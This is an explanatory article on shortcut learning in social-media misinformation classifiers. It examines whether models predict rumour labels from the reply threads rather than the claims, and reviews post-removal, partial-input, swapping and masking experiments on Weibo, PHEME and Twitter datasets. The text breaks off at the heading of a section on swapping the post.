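# Shortcut learning in misinformation classifiers: when the replies, not the claim, decide the verdict

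## What does a misinformation classifier read, and when is a cue a shortcut?

A misinformation classifier is a program that takes in a social media post, usually with some of the material around it, and returns a label such as "true" or "false". Researchers build one by training a statistical model on posts that someone has already checked, so that it reproduces the checkers' labels. Many models also take in the reply thread, the comments other users left under the post. People who recognise a falsehood often point it out there, so a model can learn to predict the label mostly from the replies and make little use of the post itself.

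A user of Weibo, the Chinese microblogging platform, posts a false report that a famous Chinese actor has died. If the replies include "fake" and "really?", and a classifier given the whole thread outputs "false", the output is correct, but it doesn't show whether the words in the post or those in the replies produced it. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (Mu, Song and colleagues, 2024) reproduces two real copies of such a rumour with identical source posts. Repliers deny the story under one copy and support it under the other. A model that reads only the source post must give both copies the same label, while a model that reads only the replies could easily give them opposite labels, even though the same claim is false both times.

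### Tasks and inputs

In most of this literature, a rumour is a claim that circulates before anyone has verified it. It may turn out to be true or false, or stay unresolved. Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues (2017), in *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media*, defend that definition against papers that use the word only for falsehoods. They divide the work into four steps. Rumour detection picks out posts that carry unverified claims, and rumour tracking collects further posts about the same claim. Stance classification labels each of those posts as supporting, denying, querying or commenting. Veracity classification, which most authors call rumour verification, then estimates whether the claim is true.

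Researchers often merge detection and verification into one task with the labels true, false, unverified and non-rumour. Mu and colleagues use "rumor detection" for both, so readers can't tell from the name alone what a model predicts. The difference affects how replies can be used as evidence. If a rumour is by definition unverified, then a reply asking "is this true?" is direct evidence of whether the post is a rumour, but much weaker evidence of whether it is false.

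The input can include several things besides the source post:

- the text of the replies
- the poster's profile, such as the number of followers, the number of past posts and whether the platform has verified the account
- attached images
- the pattern of spread, that is, who replied to or reposted whom, and when

All of this is context. It varies even when the claim does not, as the two copies of the actor rumour show.

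### How a model combines a post with its replies

A text classifier first turns words into numbers. An older method gives each word a score that rises with its frequency in the post and falls with its frequency across the whole collection. A newer method passes the text through BERT, a language model that has learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, and uses the vector (a list of numbers) it outputs. A final layer converts the vector into a probability for each label. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal weights to bring these probabilities closer to the correct labels, regardless of which part of the input the model uses to predict them.

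Threads are often too long for BERT, which accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Posts in one common Weibo dataset have 804 replies on average. The hierarchical transformer that Mu and colleagues tested therefore encodes the source post and the sequence of replies separately. A self-attention layer then computes how much each part should contribute to a combined vector, which the model uses to predict the label.

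Other models follow the shape of the conversation. Ma, Gao and Wong (2018), in *Rumor Detection on Twitter with Tree-structured Recursive Neural Networks*, built one that starts from the last replies and works up to the source post. At each post it computes a new vector h from what lies below. In simplified notation:

h = (1 − z) · s + z · c

Here s is the sum of the direct replies' vectors, each of which already includes information from the replies beneath it. The vector c combines the post's own words with s, and z is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between c and s. The vector at the source post then determines the label. If training pushes z towards 0 there, the source post's own words contribute almost nothing to that vector. The equation allows this, and so does the training objective if the replies predict the labels well enough.

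*Rumor Detection on Social Media with Bi-Directional Graph Convolutional Networks* (Bian, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) presents Bi-GCN, a model that treats a thread as a graph in which every post is a node and every reply a link. One network passes information from the source post down to the replies, and a second passes it back up. In both, each layer updates a post's vector by mixing in those of its neighbours. Every layer also receives the source post, to strengthen its influence, so the post is available throughout, though training can still give it little weight.

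### Scores, benchmarks and splits

Accuracy is the share of test items that a model labels correctly. It overstates how well a model performs when one label dominates. The stance test set for the competition described in *RumourEval 2019* (Gorrell, Kochkina and colleagues, 2019) had 1,872 posts, of which 1,476 were labelled "comment". A program that always answered "comment" would reach 79% accuracy without reading the posts. The organisers therefore ranked teams by macro F1. For each label, precision (P) is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of items that should have the label that the model finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores, with every label weighted equally. The program that always answers "comment" has a macro F1 of about 0.22.

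Six datasets recur in the research. The figures for the first four come from Mu and colleagues, those for PHEME from *Evaluating the generalisability of neural rumour verification models* (Kochkina, Hossain and colleagues, 2022), and those for RumourEval from its organisers.

| Dataset | Threads | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 1,490 | 374 true, 370 false, 374 unverified, 372 non-rumour |
| Twitter16 | 818 | 205 true, 205 false, 203 unverified, 205 non-rumour |
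| Weibo 16 | 4,664 | 2,313 false rumours, 2,351 non-rumours |
| Weibo 20 | 6,068 | 3,034 false rumours, 3,034 non-rumours |
| PHEME | 6,425 | 1,067 true, 638 false, 697 unverified, 4,023 non-rumour |
| RumourEval 2019 | 446 | 185 true, 138 false, 123 unverified; stance labels on 8,574 posts |

Dataset sizes differ somewhat between papers; Kochkina and colleagues used 1,374 threads from Twitter15 and 735 from Twitter16. The two Weibo sets contain no true rumours, so a high score there means that a model can tell debunked posts from ordinary news, which is easier than telling true rumours from false ones. In PHEME, 62.6% of the threads are non-rumours, so a model could reach that accuracy by labelling every thread a non-rumour. When Kochkina and colleagues tested a BERT model that read only PHEME's source posts, it reached 62.8% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.336.

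A score also depends on how researchers divide a dataset into training and test sets. A random split ignores dates and events. A forward chronological split trains on the oldest posts and tests on the newest. Mu and colleagues used the oldest 70% for training, the next 10% for tuning and the last 20% for testing. A backward chronological split reverses the order. An event-separated split puts all posts about a news event in the same set. PHEME covers nine events, so researchers can train on eight, test on the ninth and repeat this for each event. Twitter15 and Twitter16 lack event labels, so researchers can't split them this way. A chronological split is a weaker safeguard than an event-separated one, because an event that continues past the cut-off date, or an old rumour that resurfaces, can still appear in both sets.

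On Twitter15, Mu and colleagues measured 83.8% accuracy for Bi-GCN with a random split, 41.5% with a forward split and 49.8% with a backward one; random guessing gave 24.0%. One reason for the gap is that the dataset contains similar posts. The researchers found nine that closely resembled the rumour about the actor's death, and under random splits the hierarchical transformer correctly labelled every one of them in the test set. A model trained on "this actor has died" marked false can repeat that label for similar posts. The words of the claim can therefore be as much of a shortcut as the word "fake" in a reply.

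### What makes a cue a shortcut

The standard account of such failures is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. Its toy example is a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The network scores well on new pictures with the same arrangement but does no better than chance when the shapes move, because it learned position rather than shape.

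Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the tests they pass. Rules that fit the training data but fail on new data of the same kind are overfitted. Rules that pass both tests include shortcuts as well as the intended solution, and telling these apart requires test data that differ systematically from the training set. A random split produces test data of the same kind as the training data, so a model can score highly whether it relies on the claim or on a quirk of the dataset.

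In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether misinformation detectors rely on emotional tone. They changed the relationship between tone and truth from the training set to the test set. For instance, false posts might be mostly negative in training and mostly positive in testing. On PHEME, a detector built on the language model DeBERTa reached 89.7% accuracy with ordinary sampling but only 31.0% when the relationship changed. Tone does not make a claim true or false, and few people would defend a detector that relied on it.

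Replies are a harder case, because a reply can be evidence. One post in the RumourEval data has a picture of soldiers back on guard at the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier after a shooting in Canada. One user replies that it is apparently a hoax. Another writes that the photo was taken that morning, before the shooting. The second reply gives a specific, checkable reason to doubt the post that could not be found in the post's wording. Human fact-checkers look for this kind of evidence. The survey *Fake News Detection on Social Media* (2017) describes posts that discuss a rumour as "important sensors" of its veracity, and Gorrell and colleagues suggest that when a discussion ends in agreement, one could infer that the participants have verified the rumour.

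Data from a 2010 study, recounted by Zubiaga and colleagues, support this view. Mendoza and colleagues labelled by hand the tweets about seven true and seven false rumours. Denials made up 38% of the tweets about the false rumours and 0.4% of those about the true ones, while questions made up 17% of the tweets about the false rumours and 4% of those about the true ones. Ma and colleagues argue that the structure of the replies also helps, because a denial of a false rumour tends to attract agreement, while a denial of a true one tends to attract questions or further denials. A model that follows the reply tree could use that pattern even when a simple count of denials is inconclusive. Because such patterns do not depend on the topic, models that capture them should cope better with new events than models that memorise vocabulary. Mu and colleagues take this view furthest. They deleted the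 source posts, still recorded accuracies as high as 94.4%, and concluded that current models rely too much on the post and neglect the context.

On the opposing view, someone who asks whether a claim is true wants an assessment of that claim. A model that ignores the claim would give a different post the same label if it had the same replies, so it measures how an audience reacted. The reaction often tracks the truth, but the model cannot detect when it does not. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, according to a study that Zubiaga and colleagues cite, tweets supporting three false rumours outnumbered those challenging them by 44 to 1, 18 to 1 and 5 to 1. After the 2010 earthquake in Chile, the ratio for false rumours was about 1 to 1.

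Defenders and critics of using replies are partly applying different standards. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers to find out what researchers mean when they call a correlation spurious. In 44% of the papers, the complaint was that the correlation does not generalise to new data, and in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task. Only 4% relied on a causal definition. If reply patterns generalise, defenders can answer both complaints, since a denial is plainly relevant to whether a claim is false. Critics can grant that the cue generalises and still object that the model skips the claim it should examine.

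Relevance is difficult to measure, but experiments can at least test generalisation. A workable criterion is therefore to call a reply cue a shortcut to the extent that a model's accuracy depends on conditions of the dataset that will not hold in use. Applying this criterion requires specifying the use. Bell and Wang observe that researchers rarely specify the conditions to which a correlation should generalise, and that no correlation holds under all conditions. For example, replies will be available to a tool that sorts week-old threads for an archive, but may not be available to one that has to flag a post within minutes. The same trained model may therefore be relying on a shortcut when it is used for early flagging.

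The criterion applies to the claim's own wording too. Kochkina and colleagues trained models on Twitter15 and tested them on PHEME, which dates from about the same period. Bi-GCN, which reads the replies, fell from 88.6% accuracy to 17.9%. BERT, which reads only the source post, fell from 86.7% to 15.2%. Some of that drop presumably reflects PHEME's very different mix of labels, and Kochkina and colleagues say it is unclear whether models fail because the vocabulary changes, because they never learn the general conversational patterns, or because some rumours lack those patterns. Still, access to the claim did not protect BERT. A model can read a whole claim without doing anything that resembles checking it. Nor does accuracy always require the claim, since a model given only the replies could stay accurate if people kept replying as they do in the training data.

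## How accurate are classifiers when the original post is removed?

A model trained only on replies can be very accurate. The main evidence comes from Mu and colleagues, who deleted the source posts from two Weibo datasets and still measured accuracies of up to 93.8% and 94.4%. Each figure is the best of three results for its dataset, and the worst result was 73.0%. Two later studies of English-language threads measured scores close to chance.

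### Deleting the post on Weibo

Mu and colleagues deleted the posts to explain why their models lost accuracy on chronological splits. They suspected that the models relied on test posts that were near-copies of training posts. If so, a model trained without the posts should be about equally accurate on every split.

The researchers tested five models, each only on the datasets that contained the inputs it needed. They used Twitter15, Twitter16, the two Weibo sets and Sun-MM, a collection of 2,374 tweets with images.

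| Model | Normal input | Datasets | Input after removing the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (a simple linear classifier) | post, poster's profile | all five | profile only |
| BERT | post | all five | not run |
| Bi-GCN | post, graph of replies | Twitter15, Twitter16, Weibo 16 | not run |
| Hierarchical transformer | post, sequence of replies | Weibo 16, Weibo 20 | replies only |
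| Hybrid model | post, image | Sun-MM | image only |

The replies-only result comes from one architecture and one platform. The researchers never tested replies alone on the Twitter datasets. The only model they ran there without the post used the poster's profile, and it reached 38.3% on Twitter15 with a random split. They could have tested replies alone with Bi-GCN, which uses replies and ran on both Twitter datasets, but they left it out of the post-removal experiment.

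Removing the post does not always leave a usable signal, and attached images were less informative than the Weibo replies. On Sun-MM, the image-only model reached 72.6% accuracy with a random split, but always predicting the most common label would score about 71% on that dataset. With a forward split, the model's accuracy fell to 65.5%.

The deletion removed only the text of the source post and left the replies as users wrote them. A reply can repeat the claim. For example, "he isn't dead, his agent just posted" reveals most of a rumour about an actor's death. The replies-only model therefore runs without the post, but its input may still contain traces of the claim.

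Each accuracy below is the average of three runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made in training. For comparison, the table also includes BERT, which reads only the post.

| Accuracy (%) | Weibo 16 random | Weibo 16 forward | Weibo 16 backward | Weibo 20 random | Weibo 20 forward | Weibo 20 backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical transformer, post and replies | 95.5 | 94.6 | 79.2 | 95.9 | 85.0 | 94.0 |
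| Hierarchical transformer, replies only | 92.9 | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.5 | 85.1 | 94.4 |
| BERT, post only | 91.8 | 88.9 | 80.9 | 92.0 | 73.8 | 89.8 |

Random guessing gave 49.3% on Weibo 16 and 50.1% on Weibo 20, so every score in the table is far above chance.

In three of the six columns, deleting the post made almost no difference. The chronological test sets have about 930 posts for Weibo 16 and 1,210 for Weibo 20, so the 0.8-point loss on the Weibo 16 forward split is seven or eight posts. On the two chronological splits of Weibo 20, the replies-only model did better by one post on one split and about five on the other. Mu and colleagues don't report how much the three runs varied, and differences this small could easily be noise.

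In the other three columns, the model did worse without the post. Under random splits, it lost 2.6 points on Weibo 16 and 3.4 on Weibo 20, which fits the researchers' suspicion about near-copies. The largest loss, 6.2 points on the Weibo 16 backward split, does not fit as well, because a chronological split should contain fewer near-copies.

These comparisons use separately trained models, so they measure how accurate a model can become with a given input, not how the full model uses the replies when it has both the post and the replies.

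The replies-only model also beat BERT in five of the six columns, including by 11.3 points on the Weibo 20 forward split. But the two models have different architectures, and the replies-only model, a hierarchical transformer, gets far more text, since the replies under an average Weibo 16 post are about 80 times as long as the post. The comparison therefore doesn't show that replies are more informative than the claim itself.

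Architecture alone can shift the scores by a similar amount. With both the post and the replies, Bi-GCN reached 89.2%, 84.3% and 76.2% on the three Weibo 16 splits, 3 to 10 points below the hierarchical transformer given the same text. On the first two splits, it also scored below the hierarchical transformer trained only on replies. Comparing posts against replies fairly would require training the hierarchical transformer on posts alone, which Mu and colleagues did not do.

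### Are debunking words responsible?

Mu and colleagues hypothesize that debunking information in the replies helps the classifier decide. To support this, they computed the correlation between each word's use in a post's replies and the post's label. In both Weibo datasets, words such as "false", "really?" and "truth" correlated with false rumours, while words about daily life correlated with non-rumours.

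We would expect this if the hypothesis were true, but it is a correlation in the data and doesn't show what the trained model learned. The paper gives example words but no coefficients, so it is hard to judge how much of the 93.8% these words could account for. A more direct test would be to delete the debunking words from the replies, retrain the model and measure the drop.

The everyday words suggest a second explanation. The non-rumours in the Weibo datasets come from mainstream media accounts, and people may chat differently under a news outlet's posts than under a stranger's. Because there are only two labels, a model that recognised this chatter could label everything else a rumour and score well, even if it learned nothing about denials. Both explanations are probably partly right, and the word analysis can't show how much each contributes.

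A different Weibo dataset provides better support for the debunking account. In *SARC*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that sorts comments into groups while it learns to detect fake news. The idea is that people in different roles can express the same emotion. For example, an angry commenter may believe the story or be debunking it.

The model turns each comment into a vector and adds a score for its sentiment (negative, neutral or positive). It then compares the vector with three cluster centres, which are themselves vectors that training adjusts. If s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the similarities between a comment and the three centres, the comment's share in cluster k is

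q_k = exp(τ · s_k) / [exp(τ · s₁) + exp(τ · s₂) + exp(τ · s₃)]

where τ is a learned number that controls how sharply the model separates the clusters. The model sums the comments in each cluster, weighted by these shares, and passes the three sums to the final classifier together with a vector for the news text.

Wang and colleagues trained their model on Weibo-comp, which has 2,863 real and 3,581 fake items with an average of 16 comments each. The full model reached 96.9% accuracy. When they removed the part that reads the news text, accuracy fell 8 points to 88.9%. That is close to the 88.4% they measured for a BERT model that reads only the news text, and far above the 55.6% from labeling everything fake. So a second research group, with a different model and dataset, also got high accuracy from comments alone.

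One of the three clusters consisted mostly of debunking and sceptical comments. Its eight most frequent words included "fake", "rumor", "fabricate" and "debunk", and its comments were eight times as common under fake news as under true news. This goes further than the word analysis by Mu and colleagues, because the classifier uses the clusters in reaching its decision. However, the clusters depend on the labels. Wang and colleagues trained the clustering and the fake news detection together, and detection dominated the training objective, so training strongly favoured a cluster that tracks the label. The result shows that debunking comments are available as a cue and that a model can learn to isolate them, but not how much accuracy would remain without them.

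### Replies also change over time

Mu and colleagues conclude that changes over time seldom show up in the context of a rumour. Their reason is that random splits no longer gave consistently better results once the posts were removed. That observation is accurate but limited. Without the posts, the hierarchical transformer did slightly better on the forward split of Weibo 16 than on the random one, and slightly better on the backward split of Weibo 20.

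Accuracy still depended on the split after the posts were removed, contrary to the researchers' prediction. On Weibo 16, the replies-only model's accuracy ranged from 73.0% to 93.8%, a spread of 20.8 points, compared with 16.3 points for the full model. On Weibo 20, the spread was 9.3 points without the post and 10.9 with it. Removing the posts made the model less steady over time on Weibo 16 and not noticeably steadier on Weibo 20.

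The quoted figures of 93.8% and 94.4% come from different splits, the first forward and the second backward. A backward split is a useful experiment, but only the forward split resembles real use, where a model has to learn from past posts and judge new ones. The forward results are 93.8% on Weibo 16 and 85.1% on Weibo 20.

It is unclear why the model did badly on the Weibo 16 backward split. Macro precision (the average over the two labels) was 79.5% and macro recall was 73.2%. If the two labels were about equally common in the test set, the model would have labelled roughly 97% of the posts in one class correctly, but only about half of those in the other. These two estimates are approximate because the scores are averages of three runs, and the paper does not report which class had more errors. If it was the false rumours, the older threads may have lacked the debunking phrases that the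 model had learned from newer ones. If it was the non-rumours, people may have talked differently under news posts in the earlier period.

A change specific to replies is probably not the whole explanation. BERT, which uses only posts, also had its lowest Weibo 16 score on the backward split and its lowest Weibo 20 score on the forward split, and so did the model that uses only profiles. When models with different inputs score lowest on the same splits, a likely reason is that the collection differs between periods, for example in its topics or source accounts. Whatever the cause, a replies-only model has the same problem that Mu and colleagues found in post-based ones.

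### Comments on news articles

Researchers had compared models with and without the main text before. In *dEFEND*, Shu, Cui and colleagues (2019) worked with news articles and Twitter comments about them, so the text they removed was a full article rather than a short post. They wanted a detector that could also explain its verdicts by pointing to particular sentences and comments.

Their model, dEFEND, encodes every sentence of the article and every comment as a vector. It then computes a table of affinities between them:

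F = tanh(Cᵀ W S)

The columns of S are the sentence vectors, the columns of C are the comment vectors, and W is a matrix of learned weights. Each entry of F measures how strongly one comment relates to one sentence. The model uses F to compute a weight for each sentence and each comment, a method known as co-attention. It then combines the weighted sentences into one vector and the weighted comments into another, and passes both to the final layer.

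One false article reported that the Obama administration had granted citizenship to 2,500 Iranians. Of the comments shown for that article, dEFEND gave the most weight to one objecting that a president has no power to do this. A model that uses replies as evidence about a claim should behave this way, because the comment addresses a specific sentence in the article.

Shu and colleagues tested dEFEND on two datasets, named after the fact-checking sites that supplied the labels. PolitiFact has 415 articles, of which 65% are fake, and GossipCop has 5,816, of which 38% are fake. They kept only articles with at least three comments, trained on a random 75% of them, and averaged the results over five such splits. For comparison, they ran two existing models: HAN, which reads only the article, and HPA-BLSTM, which reads only the comments.

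| Model | Input | PolitiFact accuracy | PolitiFact F1 | GossipCop accuracy | GossipCop F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dEFEND | article and comments | 90.4% | 0.928 | 80.8% | 0.755 |
| HPA-BLSTM | comments only | 84.6% | 0.881 | 75.3% | 0.673 |
| HAN | article only | 83.7% | 0.860 | 74.2% | 0.672 |

The model that saw only comments did slightly better than the model that saw only articles on both datasets. On PolitiFact the margin was only 0.9 points, or roughly one article in a test set of about 104. Again, the two models have different architectures.

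The researchers also removed inputs from dEFEND itself. They report that removing the article lowered F1 by 4.2% and accuracy by 6.6% on PolitiFact, and F1 by 18.2% and accuracy by 6.8% on GossipCop. They don't specify whether these are percentage points or shares of the original score, but on either reading, the comments-only version was right about 84% of the time on PolitiFact and 74% to 75% on GossipCop. Removing the comments also lowered performance on both datasets, but Shu and colleagues show those results in a chart without exact figures.

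F1 fell sharply on GossipCop, where it measures how well the model finds fake articles, which are the minority in that dataset. The comments-only version's accuracy of about 75% and F1 of around 0.6 imply that it caught only about half of the fake articles, whereas the full model caught 78%. Accuracy fell less because most of the articles are true, and a model that misses many fakes can still classify those correctly. Removing the article therefore hurt the model's ability to catch fakes more than the drop in accuracy suggests.

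Part of the loss may also come from disabling co-attention, which needs both the article's sentences and the comments. Without the article, the model just averages the comment vectors. Shu and colleagues found that performance fell when they switched off co-attention but kept both inputs, so the 6.6% and 6.8% drops probably overstate how much the article's text contributed.

These results are more modest than the Weibo results. The comments-only version of dEFEND scored 19 points above the majority-label baseline on PolitiFact and about 13 above it on GossipCop, whereas the replies-only model of Mu and colleagues scored more than 40 points above chance on four of its six splits. Comments on a news article evidently carry some information about whether it is true, but far too little to determine it.

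### English-language threads

RumourEval and PHEME, unlike the Weibo datasets, include true rumours. On RumourEval 2019, Wang and colleagues' SARC model scored a macro F1 of 0.357 with all its inputs and 0.293 without the source post. BERT, given only the source post, scored 0.294. Guessing one of the three labels at random for each thread would give about 0.33. Neither the replies nor the source posts were enough on their own to beat guessing, and the full model barely did. The dataset has 445 threads, a fifth of them used for testing, so it may be too small for a model like this to learn much.

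*Bridging Cognition and Emotion* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure for PHEME, but its detector used more than replies. Removing the tweet text lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 80.1% on PHEME and from 90.6% to 83.0% on PolitiFact. The detector still had the images and the real comments, plus extra comments that the language model GPT-4o had written after seeing the tweet. For a tweet reporting that all bridges between Ottawa and Gatineau had closed, GPT-4o wrote a comment calling "shutting down all bridges" drastic. That comment remains when the tweet is removed, so the detector could still recover the claim from it.

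Gupta, Gorle and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test of reply features in *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades*. They used 563 PHEME threads with at least 15 replies, 414 about true claims and 149 about false ones. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, labelled the first 15 replies in each thread for, among other things, stance towards the original claim, stance towards the comment being answered, type of conversational act, and emotions expressed. The researchers converted these labels into statistics for each thread, such as the share of replies with a given stance. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to distinguish true claims from false ones using these statistics, and tested it on events that were not in the training data.

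The researchers measured performance with ROC-AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen true thread a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier using the shares of stances, acts and emotions in the replies reached 0.538. Adding the language model's judgement of whether each reply was accurate raised this to 0.562. A classifier using eight simple measurements of the thread's shape and timing, with no information about what anyone wrote, reached 0.539, about the same as the one using stances, acts and emotions.

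The 0.538 is a very weak signal, though Gupta and colleagues describe it as one that carries over to new events. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on true and false threads, was 52.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding more detailed features, for a total of 1,209 reply and word features, lowered the value from 0.538 to 0.488, which is unsurprising for a classifier with about twice as many features as threads.

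In the same paper, the researchers also did an analysis without separating events. They picked the ten features that best separated true from false threads across all 563, and measured the separation on those same threads. The average scores of the two groups differed by 0.83 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a large effect. Someone who saw only that number would wrongly think replies distinguish true claims from false ones quite well.

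This result isn't enough to reject the Weibo results, because the two experiments differ in nearly every respect. The Weibo model used the replies themselves, while Gupta and colleagues' classifier used only summary statistics based on a small model's labels, which no human checked. Those statistics could be identical for a denial with a good reason and one without. Their classifier also had only 15 replies per thread, far fewer than a typical Weibo thread contains. The test also wasn't strictly replies-only, since a language model needs the original claim to label stance towards it. That should have made the task easier, but performance was still close to chance.

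The most important difference may be the labels. Hardly anyone replies "fake" to the ordinary news in the Weibo datasets, whereas every thread in Gupta and colleagues' data is about a rumour, and people question true rumours too. None of these studies trained the hierarchical transformer on the replies in PHEME with whole events held out, an experiment that would help to show whether the labels or the crude features are responsible.

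## What does removing the post prove about the full model?

Mu and colleagues deleted the source posts from the Weibo data, retrained, and showed that a model can predict most of the labels from the replies alone. This sufficiency is a property of the data, so it doesn't establish that the full model, which had both the post and the replies, relied on the replies. A trained model relies on a part of its input to the extent that its predictions change when that part changes, and this depends on what that particular model learned.

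*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) makes the same point about prediction models in general. Removing an input and retraining produces a second model, and comparing the two models' errors doesn't measure how much either one relies on that input.

### A toy case

In a hypothetical set of 100 posts, half are true and half are false. Many repeat the wording of older posts, so the wording of the post predicts 90 of the labels. Words such as "fake" in the replies also predict 90. A classifier trained on both could rely on the post alone or on the replies alone. The table shows how many labels each of these two classifiers would get right. "Swapped" means that each thread receives the post or the replies of another thread, chosen at random, without retraining the classifier.

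| Full model | Normal input | Retrained on replies | Retrained on posts | Posts swapped | Replies swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the post | 90 | 90 | 90 | about 50 | 90 |
| Follows the replies | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | about 50 |

A full model that used only the wording of the post shows no drop when researchers retrain it on replies, because the retrained model learns the other cue. The retraining columns are therefore identical in both rows. The swaps distinguish the two models because they change the input while the model stays the same.

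Fisher and colleagues turn the swap into a measure called model reliance:

MR = (error after switching the input between items) / (error on the original items)

For the post, MR is 50/10 = 5 in the first row and 10/10 = 1 in the second, where 1 means no reliance. Both models are equally accurate, so this difference can't be seen from their accuracy. Fisher and colleagues therefore propose reporting the range of reliance across all models that predict about equally well. Here that range runs at least from 1 to 5.

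### Can both of Mu and colleagues' findings be true?

Mu and colleagues conclude that models depend too much on the source post, yet their replies-only model scored almost as well as the full one on several splits. Both can be true, as in the toy case. The full model may have relied on the wording of the posts, while the same architecture may have learned to use the replies when trained on them alone.

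Their evidence for over-dependence is that most models lost their consistent advantage on random splits once the posts were removed. They attribute that advantage to post wording that appears in both the training and test sets. The vocabulary of Weibo 16 fits this account. Under a random split, 28.4% of distinct words in the posts occurred in both sets, compared with 23.5% under a forward split. For replies, the figures were 26.7% and 26.2%.

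The hierarchical transformer fits less well, because even without the posts its accuracy varied widely between splits. At most, its scores suggest that repeated post wording added a few points on random splits. They don't show that the model made little use of the replies.

The data support sufficiency more directly than over-dependence, because Mu and colleagues measured sufficiency on test posts but inferred over-dependence from gaps between separately trained models.

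Their support vector machine provides better evidence of dependence on the post. On Twitter15 with a random split, it reached 73.9% accuracy with the post and the poster's profile, but only 38.3% with the profile alone. A drop this large means that the profile could not have supplied most of the full model's accuracy. However, it is hard to call the dependence excessive when the profile was such a weak predictor. This model also never received replies.

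*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) describes the same asymmetry for image classifiers. If accuracy falls after retraining without part of the input, the original model very likely used that part. If accuracy holds, either the removed part was useless or another part contained the same information.

### Partial-input models for every part

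A replies-only score is easier to interpret next to a posts-only score from the same architecture. If replies alone are enough for accurate classification and posts alone are not, an accurate full model almost certainly relies on the replies. If either is enough on its own, the scores don't show whether the full model relies on the replies.

Partial-input models became a common check in 2018, when two teams applied them to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, false or neither. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, and Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained models on the hypothesis alone. On the SNLI dataset, these models reached 69% and 67% accuracy, against 34% for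 always choosing the most common label, partly because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses tended to use words like "nobody" for contradictions.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test items into those their hypothesis-only model got right and those it got wrong. Three full-input models got 92% to 93% of the first group right, but only 69% to 73% of the second. The researchers concluded that the full models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis, which is probably right. But a model that merely reproduced the hypothesis-only predictions would have got every item in the second group wrong, so the full models must also have been using something else, whether the premise or subtler cues in the hypothesis.

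The same sorting works for threads. In the toy case, if the two cues' errors are independent, the cues agree on 82 posts and disagree on 18. Only the full model's labels on those 18 posts can show which cue it follows. If they mostly match the replies-only model's labels, that suggests the full model relies on replies, though it could also have used a cue that neither partial model captured.

Low partial-input scores can mislead too. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) designed a version of SNLI with a code word in each sentence. For example, A paired with B always meant entailment, A with F contradiction, and A with D neutral. A single code word reveals nothing about the label, but a model that sees both can score perfectly without understanding either sentence. They found a milder case in the real dataset, where adding the last noun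 of the premise raised a hypothesis-only model's score from 70.1% to 74.6%. Even if posts alone and replies alone both gave scores near chance, a thread classifier could still be exploiting an accidental combination of the two.

The check also applies to large language models. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reports that these models, given only a few examples, can answer multiple-choice questions accurately without seeing the question.

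### Blanking the post

In a masking test, researchers blank the post and run the trained model again. If its labels hardly change, that suggests the model relies on the replies. The test involves only one model, but a thread with a blank post is unlike anything in that model's training data.

Hooker and colleagues replaced 90% of the pixels in photographs with a constant value. A classifier trained on intact photographs scored 0.5% on the damaged ones, down from 76.7%, while one retrained on damaged photographs scored 63.5%. Most of the useful information was evidently still there, and the first classifier failed because the images were unlike those it was trained on. A sharp change after blanking the post may likewise occur because the full model wasn't trained on blank posts.

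*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a simple example of what determines the output in such cases. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and researchers then replace the word with a mask symbol that never occurred in training. The model has not learned how to respond to that symbol, so its prediction depends largely on its starting weights and the random seed.

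Blanking can also push predictions towards one label. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a classifier that detected a brain tumour in a scan but switched to "healthy" after they masked irrelevant regions, with the tumour still visible. They measure this bias by comparing how often the model predicts each label with and without masking:

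D = Σ p_masked · log(p_masked / p_intact)

The sum runs over the labels, and D is 0 if masking the posts leaves each label's share unchanged. If a rumour classifier labels 50% of threads "false" with the posts and 80% without them, D is about 0.19.

A bias toward one label when the post is missing can look like reliance on replies. If a classifier ignores the replies and answers "false" whenever the post is blank, removing the post leaves all its earlier "false" predictions unchanged. Researchers should therefore report the share of unchanged predictions separately for each label.

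Two corrections are possible. Hase and colleagues added copies of the training texts with most words removed, so that the model learned to handle gaps. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. But training a thread classifier on blank posts would teach it to use the replies, and so would change the reliance on replies that the test is meant to measure. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model as it is and fit a linear adjustment to its output scores, so that its labels on masked inputs match those on intact ones as closely as possible. With two labels, the adjustment has only six parameters. It can correct a general bias towards "false" but can't restore what the post contained.

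### Swapping the post

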